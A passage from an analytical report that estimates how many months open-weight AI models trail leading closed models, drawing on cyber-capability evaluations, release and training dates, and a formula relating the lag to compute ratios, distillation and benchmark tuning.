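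AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI combines the two results into a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

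The longer lag on networks could mean that open-weight models are worse at long tasks, though AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may slightly underestimate them.

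Other groups have measured similar lags. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of the tasks that models can complete, in human working time. Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about 5.7 months. Task length doubled every 5.7 months, so open-weight models could complete tasks about half as long.

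In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the figure as the distance from "today's" best open-weight model, so it includes the time since the model's release. GLM-5.3 had been out since at least 21 August, so its lag at release was probably no more than four or five months. The October figure therefore need not mean that the lag had grown since AISI's tests.

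A model that is only slightly behind in general capability may be further behind in cyber capability. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index, but UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it performed significantly below the most recent leading models in preliminary cyber tests.

### Release dates and unreleased models

All these lags start when a closed model becomes public, which can be months after its developer finished training it. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They treat Claude Fable 5 as the public release of Anthropic's Mythos and assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release.

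Amazon Ergo's lag is 175 days measured from Fable 5's release on 9 June, or 289 days measured from the assumed end of training. It is between seven and eight months measured from Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos Preview, which only selected users could access.

Which date is right depends on the question. For a government or a company that wants to fix its software before attackers get a new capability, the clock starts when it learns that the capability exists. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, count in this way. They write for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyber exploits on its own, an ability Anthropic had announced in Mythos Preview five months before their post. To compare the companies' research, it would be better to use the dates when training ended:

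lag in research = lag between releases + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Followers rarely disclose their delay. Cloutier and colleagues accept that leaders may spend more time on safety testing, but point out that long delays are not new.

Models that leading developers never release are a bigger problem. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Epoch already lists unreleased models as a reason its figures may understate the gap.

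"Far more powerful" doesn't specify a lead in months, and followers may have unreleased models too. But if the leaders' internal models were six months ahead of their public ones and followers published everything immediately, a public lag of four months would mean a lag of ten months behind the leaders' internal models. If leaders stopped releasing better models, open-weight models would soon match the best public model and the measured gap would vanish, however fast the leaders were improving in private.

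### The compute ratio implied by the lag

The lag formula also works in reverse. If followers learn every method immediately, a lag of L years implies that the leader has

R = (g × c)^L

times the follower's training compute. With g = 10 and c = 4, as before, this is 40^L:

| Measurement | Lag | Implied R |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, early 2026, ties allowed | 4 months | 3.4 |
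| Amazon Ergo at release | 175 days | 5.9 |
| Epoch AI, early 2026, higher score required | 6 months | 6.3 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 12 |

The reported difference in total compute is larger than most of these ratios. The usual estimate is that the United States has ten times as much compute as China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the US share of AI compute installed since 2022 at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent, a ratio of about seven. The formula predicts a lag of 7.5 months with R = 10 and about six months with R = 7.

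The best-known lag, four months, is therefore much shorter than the formula predicts, while the stricter measurements are about right. Several different assumptions would explain the four months equally well:

| Explanation | R | g | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap in final-run compute | 3.4 | 10 | None |
| Faster catch-up progress | 10 | 250 | None |
| Distillation | 10 | 10 | It cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 |
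| Tuning to benchmarks | 10 | 10 | The true lag is 7.5 months |

### Weighing the explanations

The available estimates don't support a smaller ratio for final training runs than for total compute, which includes the chips that serve customers and run experiments. Epoch puts GPT-5's final run at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Kimi K2.5's at 5.8 × 10²⁴, a ratio of 11. Judging by the company accounts, OpenAI's budget for final runs was also about 12 times MiniMax's. But Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and outsiders know even less about the closed models of 2026.

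Followers' final runs have also grown more slowly than the fourfold a year the formula assumes. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2024, and K2.5 took less than twice as much 13 months later, a growth rate of about 1.7-fold a year. With c = 1.7, a four-month lag implies an R of only 2.6, which makes the puzzle slightly worse.

Amazon is another reason to doubt that compute alone determines the lag. It is one of the world's largest cloud companies and almost certainly has far more compute than Moonshot, yet its model, Ergo, was much further behind. Either Amazon used little of its compute for Ergo, or Moonshot had better methods, had better data or made more use of other companies' models.

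Faster catch-up progress could explain the short lag, but a rate of 250-fold a year is well outside Epoch's 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. Such rates are sensitive to which model counts as a match and to estimates of training compute. Moonshot's K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 after 173 days with an eleventh of the compute, which implies that compute requirements fell 170-fold a year. If only K2.6 counts as a match, and it took at least as much compute as K2.5, the rate is at most 32-fold. If OpenAI also used half as much compute for GPT-5 as Epoch estimates, the rate is at most 12-fold, which is close to Epoch's best guess.

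Distillation is the easiest to reconcile with the numbers. Experiments suggest that it reduces the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold, and a factor of 3 would be enough. However, measured values of g may already include some of this saving.

CAISI's tests of V4 Pro, where the choice of benchmarks changed the lag by six months, directly support the idea that open-weight models are tuned to benchmarks. Epoch also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for their daily work even though K3 scores higher on their benchmarks. But tuning can't fully explain the short lags, since AISI found a lag of only four months on its own cyber tasks.

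Measurement probably explains a good part of the discrepancy. Replacing Epoch's tie rule with a strict one raises the implied R from 3.4 to 6.3, close to the sevenfold difference in installed compute. Distillation could easily explain the rest. If leaders' unreleased models are months ahead, there is more to explain, since an internal lag of ten months would imply an R of about 22.

### What a stable lag shows

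The average lags from Epoch and Dborin have stayed between three and five months while closed models improved greatly, which is hard to explain unless efficiency gains reach followers in some form. If leaders had kept all their new methods secret and followers had found none of their own, followers' effective compute would have grown only fourfold a year, through compute growth alone. With g = 10, leaders' effective compute would have grown 40-fold a year, so the measured lag would have lengthened by about 7.5 months every year.

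The lag also limits how long methods can take to spread, because even a follower with as much compute as the leader falls behind if it learns each method late. With g = 10 and c = 4, a four-month lag allows an average delay of at most 6.4 months, and an eight-month lag allows about 13. A follower with less compute than the leader has less room for delay. These limits apply only if followers depend on the leader's methods, since a follower that distills the leader's model or invents an equivalent method can keep up without learning the original.

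For the same reason, a stable lag is not enough to establish its cause. Papers, departing staff, independent research and distillation all raise the follower's capability, and the lag reflects only their combined effect. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. If the leader's compute doubled relative to the follower's in one year and distillation became twice as effective, the lag could stay the same, although the follower would depend much more on access to the leader's models.
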